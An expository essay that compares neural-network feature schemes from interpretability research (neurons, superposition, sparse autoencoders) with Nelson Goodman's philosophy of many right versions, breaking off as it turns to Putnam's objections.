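# Goodman's many right versions and neural network features: does a feature have one true meaning?

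## What a feature is, and three questions about it

A neural network is a program that runs on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does its job well. Nobody writes the weights by hand, so nobody knows in advance how the finished network works. In the field of mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to find out by examining the parts of trained networks. They mostly study *features*, which are units inside the network that they pick out and then usually describe in words ("red", "past tense", "borzoi detector").

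When a researcher labels a unit "red", is there a fact about what the unit really represents that makes the label right or wrong? Or could someone else divide the same network into different units, give them different labels, and be just as right? The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978) that there are many equally right descriptions of things, and that there is no way the world is apart from all such descriptions. He wrote nothing about neural networks, but his view seems to fit this question well. People in the field have arrived at the question without him. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list among the open problems whether researchers should accept several valid interpretations of one network or expect a unique one.

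### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network processes an input, such as a picture or some text, in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called its *activation* for that input, and passes it to the next layer. In a large language model the list has thousands of entries, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call such lists "opaque to a human reader". The list can be thought of as a position. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, three fix a point in a room, and d numbers fix a point in a space of d dimensions. Each input's activation is a point in that space, and dividing activations into features means choosing a way to describe where the point is.

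The obvious way is entry by entry. A *neuron* is a single unit in a layer, and its output is one entry in the list. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, researchers mostly use the word for the units in the middle of an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. In its simplest form, the block multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately (for example, turning negative numbers into zero), and multiplies the results by a second matrix. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron's immediate effect on the rest of the network is therefore to add its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, the running total that all the layers read from and write to.

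A neuron is a special case of a *direction* in the space. For a vector φ of length 1 and an activation h, the number φᵀh measures how far h extends along φ. You compute it by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If φ has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else, φᵀh is the output of one neuron. If φ has several nonzero entries, φᵀh combines the outputs of several neurons. The best-known examples of directions with a meaning come from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if the space had a direction for gender and another for royalty.

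*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why individual neurons can be worth studying even if a feature can be any direction. Suppose we apply an invertible matrix M to a word embedding and M⁻¹ to the weights that come next. The two changes cancel and the model behaves identically, even though its axes are totally different, so nothing distinguishes the axes of such a space from its other directions. Inside an MLP block the changes don't cancel, because the nonlinear function works on each entry separately, and mixing the entries beforehand changes the output. The paper uses the term *privileged basis* for the axes of a space like this, and generally keeps the word "neuron" for them. A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask whether an individual neuron has a meaning, but doesn't guarantee that it has one.

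### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

For years the answer seemed to be no. The most famous counterexample was a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron "polysemantic", and their leading explanation has been *superposition*, in which the network encodes more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold a great many more that are nearly at right angles. If the network uses those, the features interfere with one another slightly, which matters little as long as few are active at once. Each neuron then helps encode several unrelated things.

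Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen by building it in miniature. They took vectors x of n made-up features, had a tiny network squeeze each one into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and trained it to get the original back:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, and some features counted for more than others in the score. When every feature was always active, a network with 20 features and 5 dimensions kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. As S rose and most features became absent on most inputs, the network began to store extra features, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions along the same line. Networks without the ReLU never stored extra features, however rare the features were.

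The experiment is good evidence that superposition is possible, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks. Caution is especially needed when asking which features a network *really* has. The experimenters had no ground truth about features in real data, so they invented features and built the toy network's input from them. That gave the question a right answer for the toy network, but nobody has supplied one for a language model.

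Still, if superposition is even roughly right, neurons are the wrong place to look, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, drew that conclusion: the neuron is the network's most natural unit of computation and yet not "a natural unit for human understanding". The tool they and others turned to is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second, small network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. An encoder turns an activation h into a longer list z, usually several times as long. A decoder D turns z back into an approximation of h. Each entry of z is a *latent*, and each latent has its own direction, which the decoder adds in proportion to the latent's value. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over a large number of activations:

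‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the error in rebuilding h. The right-hand term adds up the absolute sizes of the latents, and its effect is to push most of them to zero. The number λ sets how much accuracy the SAE will give up for how much sparsity. (Engineers also fix the length of each decoder direction, since otherwise an SAE can shrink every latent, stretch every direction to match, and collect a better score for nothing.)

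Neither term measures meaning. Researchers hope that sparse latents will be meaningful, and they often look that way, but the link is an assumption. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that it fails in the limit, where an ever larger and sparser dictionary has one latent per data point and reconstructs everything without explaining any of it. At practical sizes, the reconstruction is poor. In one experiment the paper recounts, researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, which then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A person or another language model labels each latent after training, by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly and guessing what they have in common. Training SAEs on the same data from different random starts can also produce substantially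 different latents.

Barez and colleagues are careful to call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, and in 2026 many researchers went back to studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of mixture-of-experts neuron activations on each pass through a recent open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its language-modelling loss rose by only 2.9%. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread the original evidence for superposition, some of which Cammarata had helped to find. The paper estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in another Qwen model have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative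 sides separately.

Cammarata concedes that the figure depends on the threshold for "one thing", for instance on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one or two. Tigges and colleagues concede the same about the label "polysemantic". The measurements are solid enough, but whether a neuron has a single meaning depends partly on the neuron and partly on how the person counting has divided up meanings. Goodman cared about this sort of dependence.

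### Inside the network or out in the world

So far "feature" has meant a unit inside the network. Researchers also use it for a property of the input, and often switch between the two within a single paper. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher on the discussion forum LessWrong, collects specimens. An influential 2020 paper by Chris Olah and colleagues has the sentence "Features are connected by weights", where features must be inside the network, since weights don't connect dogs' heads. The same paper has neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", and those are in the photograph. Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for properties of the input and now and then slip the other way. They also consider three working definitions of a feature and decline to commit themselves to any, and Sharkey and colleagues report that a satisfactory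 formal definition is still missing. (Hence the word "latent" for SAE units: "feature" already had too many jobs.)

The essay's remedy is to distinguish, as philosophers of mind do, between a representation's *vehicle*, which does the representing, and its *content*, which is what it represents. On a map, the vehicle is a blue line and the content is a river. In a network, the vehicle might be a neuron or a direction, and the content might be the colour red. It seems best to use "feature" for the vehicle and treat its content as a separate question, because people can then agree that a network contains a certain direction while still disagreeing about what it stands for. A *feature scheme* is a whole way of dividing activations into features.

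Barez and colleagues define a feature associated with a concept as a geometric structure in activation space that is both predictive of the concept and causally relevant to it. The definition ties a vehicle (the structure) to a content (the concept). It is a sensible working definition, and it contains three separate claims: that the structure is a proper unit to pick out, that it predicts the concept, and that it affects what the network does.

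### Three questions in one

"What does this feature really represent?" runs those claims together, and people who argue about it are often answering different questions.

*Which units are there?* Someone has to divide the activations into features, by neurons, SAE latents or some other method, before anyone can ask what a feature means. Sharkey and colleagues call this step decomposition and write of carving a network "at its joints", which assumes that the network has natural divisions. Decomposing whole models into interpretable components was for a long time the main project of the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team's priorities have shifted substantially towards nearer-term safety work over the past year, so researchers can evidently do useful work with activations without settling this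 question.

*Which concept does a unit stand for?* The usual evidence is the set of inputs that activate the unit.

*What does changing it do?* The evidence comes from an *intervention*, a deliberate change to a network's activations, made to see how its output changes. In a simple example from Sharkey and colleagues, a language model runs on "the capital of France is", but part of its activations is replaced with the corresponding part from a run on "the capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the replaced part matters to the difference between the two prompts. It may have nothing to do with what they share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Other interventions set a unit to zero or push the activation along some direction.

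Sharkey and colleagues treat what activates a unit and what the unit goes on to cause as two parts of one step, description. There is a good case for separating them, because they can lead to different descriptions of the same unit. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example from the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One of its neurons adds the word "John" to the output both on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on a prompt about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics of the two prompts seem unrelated, and the existing automatic description, generated from the inputs that activate the neuron, doesn't mention John. Across the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Neurons that seem to have several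 meanings when described by their inputs may often have a single meaning when described by their effect on the output.

Goodman's view need not be equally plausible for all three questions. People plausibly have some freedom in how they divide up a space or choose a label, but it is much harder to believe that they have any over whether the model answers "Rome".

### One layer, two schemes

A very small network is enough to show how two feature schemes can compete. Suppose its inputs are coloured shapes, each red or blue and each a square or a circle. Let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and let s be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle. If one layer's activation is the pair (c, s), the four possible inputs give activations at the corners of a square.

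Scheme A uses the axes as they stand, and its features are colour and shape. Scheme B uses the diagonals:

u = (c + s)/√2, v = (c − s)/√2

| Input | A: colour (c) | A: shape (s) | B: u | B: v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | +1 | +1 | +√2 | 0 |
| Red circle | +1 | −1 | 0 | +√2 |
| Blue square | −1 | +1 | 0 | −√2 |
| Blue circle | −1 | −1 | −√2 | 0 |

Both schemes describe every activation exactly, and you can convert B back to A with c = (u + v)/√2 and s = (u − v)/√2. Put into words, though, A's features are properties that any object might have, while B's are closer to a list of objects. The feature u is positive for red squares, negative for blue circles, and zero for everything else, and v works the same way for red circles and blue squares.

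B is sparser than A. On every input, A has two nonzero coordinates and B has one. The SAE measures sparsity by the sum of the coordinates' absolute values, which is 2 for A and √2, about 1.41, for B. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so B has the lower loss for any positive λ. SAE latents usually can't be negative, so in practice each coordinate would split into two latents, one for each sign. This leaves both sums unchanged and makes the contrast clearer. A's dictionary becomes red, blue, square and circle, with two active at a time, and B's becomes the four kinds of object, with one active at a time.

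A later layer might read only c, perhaps because the network's job is to sort things by colour. In scheme A its rule is "output the colour". In scheme B the rule is "add u and v and divide by √2", which needs two features where A needs one. So scheme B describes the activations more briefly but needs a longer description of what the network does with them. A commenter on the LessWrong essay pointed out more generally that the features people find by local statistics need not be the ones they find by effect on the whole computation. If the later layer instead picked out red squares and ignored everything else, scheme B would give the shorter rule, because it would need only u.

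The colours and shapes are adapted from Olah's *Distributed Representations* (2023), which took them from a 1989 paper by Thorpe on codes in neuroscience. Olah compares a code that has one neuron for every pairing of shape and colour with a code that has separate neurons for shapes and for colours. Those are different arrangements of neurons, whereas A and B are two descriptions of the same activations, so it is harder to say that the network itself determines which description is right. Olah also notes that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the activations, could find "red" in the code with a neuron for every pairing, even though Olah doesn't think that code has a "red" feature. Similarly, a probe could recover the colour in the table perfectly by reading c or by adding u and v, so its success would give no reason to prefer A to B.

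## Goodman's account of versions and rightness

Schemes A and B describe the same four activations exactly, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. The same is true of the two statements Goodman (1978) begins with, although his seem to contradict each other. "The sun always moves" is true if you treat the earth as fixed, and "The sun never moves" is true if you treat the sun as fixed. In *Ways of Worldmaking*, he asks whether we should conclude that the statements describe different worlds.

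"The sun always moves" and "the sun never moves" can both be true of a single world if each is short for a longer sentence that specifies a frame of reference. But a frame of reference seems to belong to a way of describing the sky, not to the sky itself. Someone can tell you how things are under one frame or several, but Goodman thinks nobody can tell you how they are apart from every frame.

Goodman considers motion a rather weak example, because astronomers can routinely convert one frame's description into another's. There are no ready rules for converting biology into physics, and none at all for converting either into a Van Gogh, or a Van Gogh into a Canaletto. He calls all of these *versions*. A version is any description, theory or picture that organises things into kinds and objects, using words, numbers, pictures, sounds or any other symbols. *Goodman's Many Worlds* (Declos, 2019)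 collects the examples Goodman accepts, including the astronomy of Ptolemy and of Copernicus, the theories of the earliest Greek philosophers, and the logical systems in Goodman's own earlier books. A feature scheme would also fit on this list, though Goodman never considered one.

Goodman denies that a version is right because it matches the world, since nobody can compare a version with a world that no one has described, pictured or perceived. He doesn't forbid belief in an underlying world, but he thinks such a world serves no purpose and is on the whole "a world well lost".

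The more modest part of Goodman's pluralism is that many versions are interesting and important in their own right, and we needn't assume that they all reduce to one. His usual opponent is the physicalist, who expects every other version either to reduce to physics or to turn out false or meaningless. Goodman replies that the evidence for such a reduction is negligible and that physics itself is fragmentary and unstable. He also asks how anyone would reduce James Joyce to physics. He accepts the sciences at full value and objects only to giving one of them a monopoly. His full position, *irrealism*, is that there are many right versions and no world apart from them by which to choose between them. It includes the much bolder claim that because right versions conflict, there are many actual worlds, which needs a separate argument.

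### Where the view came from

Goodman places himself at the end of a line that starts with Kant, who held that the mind supplies much of the structure we find in the world. C. I. Lewis, who taught Goodman at Harvard, moved the source of structure from the mind to our concepts, and Goodman moved it to the symbol systems of science, art, perception and everyday talk. He found the idea that there are many worlds, and that symbols help to form them, in the German philosopher Ernst Cassirer. Cassirer had pursued it by comparing myth, religion, language, art and science across cultures, whereas Goodman preferred to analyse how different sorts of symbols work.

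The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) makes a good case that Goodman was continuing the work of Rudolf Carnap, the leading logical empiricist, though readers often take him for Carnap's opponent. In 1928 Carnap had shown how one might build a description of the world, by definitions alone, from a small stock of basic elements. Goodman's dissertation points out that Carnap himself regarded the choice of elements as free. Carnap later extended the same tolerance to rival logics and languages, and Goodman extended it to the arts.

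Goodman's main disagreement was with Lewis, who thought that experience contains something beyond doubt. On Lewis's view, even if you are wrong that you saw a plane, you can't be wrong that there was a red spot in the middle of your visual field. Goodman replied that people can revise even these judgements. Suppose you looked at an apple a moment ago and judged that you saw a blue spot, but you now see a red one. If you know that the apple and the conditions haven't changed, you have a reason to take back the earlier judgement. So whether to accept even the simplest report of experience depends on how well it fits with your other beliefs.

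A network's activations seem a better candidate for something simply given, because they are numbers in a computer's memory and anyone who runs the same model on the same input should get the same ones. Goodman could answer that a list of numbers is already a version, since someone has divided it into layers and entries. That seems fair, but researchers with rival feature schemes all share this version, while Goodman's painters and physicists share nothing comparable.

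### Five ways to make one version from another

Nobody makes a version from nothing. We start with one we already have and remake it, and Goodman describes five ways of doing so.

*Composition and decomposition* means putting things together and taking them apart, usually with the help of names. In a baseball game, "the ball in play" is a single thing under the rules, but the players may use a dozen baseballs. The ball in play consists of a stretch of one baseball's history, then a stretch of another's, and so on. If someone asks whether this is the same ball as an hour ago, the proper response is "Same what?", because it may be the same ball in play but a different baseball. Researchers face the same kind of question when they train two SAEs from different random starts and ask whether both have found the same features.

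*Weighting* keeps the same things and changes which of them matter. Goodman imagines two histories of the Renaissance that both cover the battles and the arts. One stresses the battles and the other the arts, so readers come away with two different Renaissances. He treats the choice of kinds in the same way. Two people can agree that a class of things exists while only one of them thinks it worth using in descriptions and predictions. Goodman calls the classes worth using "relevant" kinds. He avoids the word "natural", partly because these classes include musical works and types of machine, and partly because the word suggests a priority that he thinks they lack. He would have disliked the phrase about carving a network at its joints. On his account, someone who studies neurons has given extra weight to the axes of a space that also contains every other direction.

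*Ordering* changes how things are arranged. Sorting colours by wavelength gives a straight line, with red at one end and violet at the other. The standard ordering of hues is a circle, with red and violet close together.

*Deletion and supplementation* means leaving material out and filling material in. A digital thermometer that reads in tenths of a degree deletes every temperature between 90 and 90.1. People supplement what they are shown when an experimenter flashes two spots of light in quick succession, a short distance apart, and they normally see one spot moving across the gap. The psychologist Paul Kolers found that if the first spot is round and the second square, people see it change smoothly from one shape to the other on the way. If he put a barrier of light between the two positions, they saw the spot move around it. An SAE deletes on a large scale, since its description leaves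 out whatever its latents fail to rebuild.

*Deformation* changes the shape of what is already there. A physicist fits a smooth curve to rough measurements, and the curve may miss every one of them. You can call this a correction or a distortion, depending on your point of view.

Goodman warns that the list is incomplete and untidy, and that many examples fit under more than one heading. The change from scheme A to scheme B, for instance, counts as decomposition if you think of it as breaking up colours and shapes and combining them into kinds of object, and as weighting if you think the space contained both pairs of directions all along. The list is too loose to be a theory, and it doesn't help predict which versions will succeed. But it does show how much a person can change in a description without stating anything false, so truth may be of little help in choosing between two people's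 different descriptions of the same thing.

### Why rightness is wider than truth

Goodman's general standard for versions is *rightness*, which he explains as fit. A right version fits what it refers to, other versions, or established ways of organising things. Truth is the kind of rightness that applies to statements. Goodman calls it "a narrow species of rightness" in *Notes on the Well-Made World*, a 1984 essay in *Partisan Review*.

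Many things can be right even though they can't be true or false. Goodman's example is a picture of a huge yellow wrecked antique car. The picture doesn't state anything, such as that the antique car is wrecked or that the wrecked car is yellow, and neither does the phrase "the huge yellow wrecked antique car". But either can be right or wrong for a particular car.

For Goodman, even a statement needs more than truth to be right. In one of his stories, a guard is ordered to shoot any captive who moves. He immediately shoots them all and explains that they were moving rapidly around the earth's axis and around the sun. His explanation is true, but it relies on a disastrously wrong frame of reference.

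Goodman also denies that truth is necessary for rightness, but his argument for this is weaker. Scientists often pass over the exact, untidy truth about their measurements in favour of a simple law that fits them only roughly, which Goodman calls "the nearest amenable and illuminating lie". A defender of truth can reply that such laws are true when read as approximations. Goodman answers that, on either reading, scientists prefer the approximation to the more exact truth. They do, but only if the law is close to the measurements. The example shows that people give up some exactness for simplicity, but truth still limits a good deal which simplifications they can accept.

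Goodman is mainly interested in categories, but he discusses arguments first. A valid deductive argument can have false premises, but if its premises are true, so is its conclusion. Induction is less closely tied to truth, because an inductive argument can be right in every respect, have true premises, and still lead to a false conclusion. To be right, an inductive argument must also use the right categories, which he illustrates with his invented colour word "grue". Categories are even less closely tied to truth, because a word such as "green" is not itself true or false, though a statement that uses it can be.

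It follows that nobody can argue that a categorisation is true. Goodman says a person who proposes one must show "not that it is true but what it can do", which he describes as "less like arguing than selling". He had his own work in mind. A critic had complained that he declared, without argument, that denotation (the relation between a name and what it names) is the core of representation. Goodman replied that he was proposing a way of sorting things. He could support it only by pointing out the likenesses it reveals, the confusions it clears up, and how well it works with the rest of his theory of symbols.

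This is useful for thinking about features if we distinguish categories from statements. Scheme A is a categorisation, so, like the metric system, it is neither true nor false. The statement "c is +1 for every red input" is true, but would be false if the layer produced different numbers. A researcher who labels a unit "red" usually means to make a statement too, such as that the unit is active on red things and nothing else. Counterexamples can show that statement to be false even if Goodman is right about categories.

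"Selling" also makes the choice of categories sound more arbitrary than it has to be. Someone who recommends scheme A for a network that sorts objects by colour can point out that it gives the next layer a shorter rule. Whether a shorter rule is worth having depends on what the person choosing the scheme wants, but the rule's length is the same for everyone once the notation and the way of measuring length are fixed.

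### Points, lines and nests of regions

Goodman had a precise test for one kind of rightness, that of definitions in formal systems. He worked it out in *The Structure of Appearance* (1951) and relied on it again in 1978. Philosophers had traditionally required a defining expression to have the same meaning as the expression it defines. Some doubted that "same meaning" was clear enough and required only that the two expressions pick out exactly the same things. Goodman thinks even this requirement is too strict, and he uses the points of geometry to show why.

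Suppose you want to describe a flat surface, and your system has lines and regions in it but no points. You need something to do the job of the point 2 centimetres from the left edge and 3 centimetres from the bottom. One option is a pair of lines, the vertical line 2 centimetres from the left and the horizontal line 3 centimetres from the bottom. Another is an endless nest of discs with the same centre, with radii of 1 centimetre, half a centimetre, a quarter, and so on. (The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead used concentric spheres in this way to define points in space.)

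The pair has two members and the nest has infinitely many, so "point" can't refer to both. But either definition works. To find out whether the point lies on a particular vertical line, you check whether that line is a member of the pair or, if points are nests, whether every disc in the nest touches the line. The two methods always give the same answer.

Goodman's test requires only that a set of definitions preserve structure, a condition he calls extensional isomorphism. Polański (2009), in *Goodman's Extensional Isomorphism and Syntactical Interpretations*, quotes the original wording, which amounts to consistent replacement, where every basic element of the old system gets exactly one replacement and different elements get different ones. The test applies to a whole system of definitions at once because it concerns the relations between points, not what any single point consists of.

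The replacement need not work in reverse. You can replace each point with a pair of lines, but if you then replace the lines one at a time, you only get other pairs, never an undivided point. Polański restated the idea in mathematical logic and proved that whenever such a replacement exists, a fixed method translates every true sentence about the points into a true sentence about their replacements.

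On this view, someone who defines points as pairs of lines isn't claiming that points are merely lines. Goodman finds the same issue in early Greek philosophy, when Thales said that everything comes from water. Anaximander objected that earth, air, fire and water all change into one another, so there was no reason to pick water. Goodman agrees that Thales' system was no better justified than its three rivals. But he thinks Thales' critics made a mistake when they inferred that all the systems were wrong from the fact that none was exclusively right. We can do without any one of the systems as long as we keep at least one other. It would be the same mistake to argue that neural networks have no features just because researchers can divide up the activations in several ways.

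Schemes A and B pass the test in both directions, since each converts exactly into the other. But that result depends on which relations count as the structure. The distance between any two activations is the same in both schemes, while the number of nonzero coordinates differs. A researcher who thinks sparsity reveals something about how the network works will therefore deny that B merely redescribes A. Goodman's test can't settle the disagreement, because you have to choose which relations to preserve before you can apply it. Interpretability researchers have not agreed on that choice the way geometers more or less had.

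### The restraints

In the foreword to *Ways of Worldmaking*, Goodman describes his position as "a radical relativism under rigorous restraints". His critics have tended to pay more attention to the relativism than to the restraints. De Donato-Rodríguez (2009), in *Construction and Worldmaking*, defends him against the charge that on his view anything goes. Goodman's strict standards for what counts as a right version give this defence ample support.

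Goodman holds that wrong versions make no worlds. Putting symbols together at random no more makes a world, he says, than putting pieces of wood together at random makes a chair. Some critics challenged him to produce an extra planet or a tender beefsteak by describing one. In the *Partisan Review* essay he answers that only true descriptions make anything, and that a true description can be hard work to produce. He also anticipates the obvious reply that descriptions then "make" only what was already there.

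Goodman replies that finding what is already there involves a good deal of making. He imagines sitting in a cluttered waiting room, where he gradually picks out two speakers in a bookcase, a receiver and turntable in a cabinet, and a remote control on the mantelpiece. The stereo system was there before he noticed it, but to find it he had to separate the components from their surroundings, sort them by function and unite them into a whole. A visitor who had never come across such equipment couldn't have done so. Researchers who pick out a mechanism inside a network go through much the same steps. The example is convincing as an account of finding a stereo, but much less convincing as an account of making one.

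Right versions also differ in what they are good for. We could group tomatoes, triangles, typewriters, tyrants and tornadoes into a single kind, but Goodman points out that nobody has any use for it. De Donato-Rodríguez borrows a sharper case from the philosopher Carl Hempel, in which we measure time by the Dalai Lama's pulse. Whenever his heart sped up, every other process in the universe would count as slowing down, and physicists could no longer state simple laws. De Donato-Rodríguez argues that Goodman would reject this clock because it fails a minimal standard of simplicity.

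Goodman thought it achieved very little just to admit that alternatives exist. He wrote in 1978 that "a broad mind is no substitute for hard work", but he had held this view since his dissertation. Cohnitz (2006), in *Starmaking*, quotes the dissertation's preface, where Goodman remarks that hardly anything is emptier than the relativism of someone who declares a willingness to accept other solutions but never looks for one. Recognising that many systems would be equally satisfactory is only the first step towards building one of them.

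Finally, a description can be relative to a system without being subjective. In Goodman's example, a description of how a stewardess moves on a plane can be wrong from the control tower and right from a passenger's seat. Whether it is right depends on where you measure from, not on anyone's opinion. Similarly, the moving spot of light that people see in Kolers's experiments corresponds to no moving object, but psychologists have studied it as objectively as physicists study anything. In the same way, the value of u for a red square is √2 for anyone who adopts scheme B, even if they think the scheme is a bad idea.

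Goodman still has to explain what makes a version wrong if there is no independent world for it to get wrong. In the 1984 essay, he argues that coherence is not enough, because a false version can be as coherent as a right one. He suggests that a version might fail somewhat like a badly assembled jigsaw puzzle or a motor that won't run. His detailed account depends heavily on practice. A version has to fit the beliefs we are least willing to give up, and it normally has to use categories with a record of successful use, though inventive people can change the categories.

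This makes rightness look like whatever a community ends up accepting. In *Ways of Worldmaking* Goodman suggests that total and permanent acceptability is enough for rightness, although in a 1984 footnote he denies that he meant to define truth as ultimate acceptability. De Donato-Rodríguez reports an objection even to the weaker claim that such acceptability is enough. Creatures with much poorer senses than ours could arrive at a theory that fully satisfied their standards but was completely false.

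Goodman's account of testing leaves him open to this objection. He doesn't think anyone can prove that our tests for rightness lead to right conclusions, or even improve our chances of reaching them. He writes that justifying the tests may primarily mean showing "not that they are reliable but that they are authoritative". But a broken motor doesn't start because mechanics agree that it meets their standards. If a wrong version is like a broken motor, then some failures don't depend on what anyone accepts, and authority is not enough to explain them.

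## From conflicting versions to many worlds: the argument and its critics

If two versions contradict each other, they can't both match one world. But Goodman doesn't explain rightness as a match with the world, so he can allow that contradictory versions are sometimes both right. In the last chapter of *Ways of Worldmaking*, Goodman argues that some of them are, and that we must therefore accept many actual worlds if we accept any. In outline, the argument runs:

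1. Some right versions conflict.
2. Conflicting statements cannot both be true in one world.
3. In some of these conflicts, neither statement is false.
4. Adding "according to system S" to each statement does not reconcile them.
5. So the statements are true in different worlds, if they are true in any.

The conclusion is about actual worlds, not the merely possible ones philosophers use to discuss how things might have gone. The argument applies only to versions made up of statements. Goodman also wanted to say that painters make worlds, but Declos, who defends much of the argument, thinks it can't show that. Two paintings may conflict, but calling both right doesn't produce a contradiction.

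Goodman rules out contradictions within one world because, in standard logic, a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose "the earth moves" and "the earth does not move" were both true in the same world. If the earth moves, then either the earth moves or the moon is cheese. But the earth does not move, so the moon is cheese. The same two steps would prove any statement, leaving no difference between truth and falsity.

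Most apparent conflicts are harmless, as Goodman agrees. "All soldiers carry bows and arrows" and "No soldiers carry bows and arrows" are both true, of soldiers in different eras. An apple can be red on the outside and white on the inside. In such cases the speaker has left something out, and once it is restored, the two statements describe different parts of one world. This doesn't work so easily for "The earth always stands still" and "The earth dances the role of Petrouchka" (the puppet in Stravinsky's ballet), because both are about the whole earth all the time. Readers who think the earth really moves, whatever anyone's frame of reference, can use Goodman's substitute example, in which the earth rotates clockwise as seen from above the South Pole and counterclockwise as seen from above the North Pole.

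### The kings of Sparta

Goodman objects to the obvious way of reconciling conflicting statements, which is to name the system in each one, because it would reconcile any two statements. It makes the claims about the earth compatible, since the earth stands still in Ptolemy's system and dances in a Stravinskian one. But Herodotus wrote that the kings of Sparta had two votes, and Thucydides wrote that they had only one, so at least one historian was wrong. "According to Herodotus, the kings had two votes" and "According to Thucydides, the kings had one vote" are nevertheless both true, and they would be true even if Sparta had never had a king.

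The phrase "according to Herodotus" changes the subject from the kings to Herodotus. To make a claim about the kings, you have to add that Herodotus was right. If you add the same about Thucydides, the contradiction returns. In the 1984 essay, Goodman points out that some versions put the earth on the back of a tortoise, so we learn nothing about the earth from knowing only that a system includes a statement.

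He is right about "according to", but a statement relative to a frame of reference, such as "the earth rotates relative to the sun", is about the earth and the sun, not anyone's opinion of them. Goodman (1984) argues that such statements don't help either. If "the earth moves relative to the sun" means "if the sun is at rest, the earth moves", then each half needs its own frame of reference, and so on without end. But you can avoid the regress by describing which side of the earth faces the sun at each moment, without calling anything "at rest". Goodman himself offered such a restatement in 1978, saying that the spatial relations between the earth and the sun vary with time according to some formula.

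Goodman objects that the 1978 restatement leaves open whether the earth moves. It is even compatible with the earth rotating for a while and then stopping while the sun goes round it. He says an astronomer can't make observations with such a neutral statement, any more than you can find your way round a city with a map if you don't know where you are on it. Declos adds that nobody warns a pedestrian by shouting that, within a geocentric system, the bus is moving.

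This shows that people need a frame of reference, but not that the frames belong to different worlds. "It's raining" can be true in Glasgow and false in Cairo. People rarely name the city, and they would lose something useful if they could only talk about rainfall over the whole planet, but nobody concludes that Glasgow and Cairo are in different worlds. The red dot on a city map is just as useful, but it doesn't mark a difference in the city. So the example of motion gives the argument little support.

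### What points consist of

Goodman's better example comes from geometry. Take a flat square whose edges run vertically and horizontally, and compare two statements:

- Every point consists of a vertical line and a horizontal line.
- No point consists of lines or of anything else.

A geometer can build a correct system on either statement, by defining points as pairs of lines or by treating points as basic. Goodman tries to reconcile the statements in two ways and thinks both fail.

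He first tries to restrict each statement to its own domain, as we did with the soldiers. Points can consist of lines if the square contains only lines and combinations of lines, and they consist of nothing else if it contains only points. But each statement is about every point, so we can't apply one to some of the points and the other to the rest. If the square contains both points and lines, the two statements contradict each other.

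He then tries to restate them in terms of what the systems have in common. One becomes the claim that one correct system pairs every point with a combination of a vertical and a horizontal line, and the other that another correct system pairs no point with a combination of other things. Both new claims can be true in a world that contains points as well as lines. But they don't specify what a point consists of, which is where the original statements conflicted.

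The loss may seem small, since what a point consists of seems to be up to whoever builds the system, while the pairing seems to be a matter of fact. Goodman replies that if the make-up of points is a convention, so are the points and the lines. We can describe the square as a collection of points, of lines or of regions, or as a single undivided lump, and no two of these are the same thing. If each description merely reflects a convention, they can't all be describing the undivided lump, because that is one of the conventional descriptions. For the same reason, they can't be describing the combination of all the points, lines and regions. Goodman concludes that "the onion is peeled down to its empty core", meaning that nothing is left when we strip away every convention.

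Goodman (1984) extends the point to motion. He says the supposedly neutral account in terms of distances isn't neutral, because distance also depends on the frame of reference. He is right about distance under special relativity, but the same theory defines a quantity called the spacetime interval, which combines the distance and time between two events and is the same in every unaccelerated frame. Goodman could correctly reply that events and intervals belong to yet another version, but two physicists who use different frames can both accept that version and use it to check that they agree. The onion argument may show that no description is neutral between all versions. But to put two particular versions in different worlds, Goodman would have to show at least that they have no adequate description in common.

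### Three objects or seven

In the lecture *Irrealism and Deconstruction*, Hilary Putnam, Goodman's colleague at Harvard, agrees with Goodman that there are many right versions and that none of them is the one true description of reality. But Putnam denies that versions such as the two systems of geometry really conflict.

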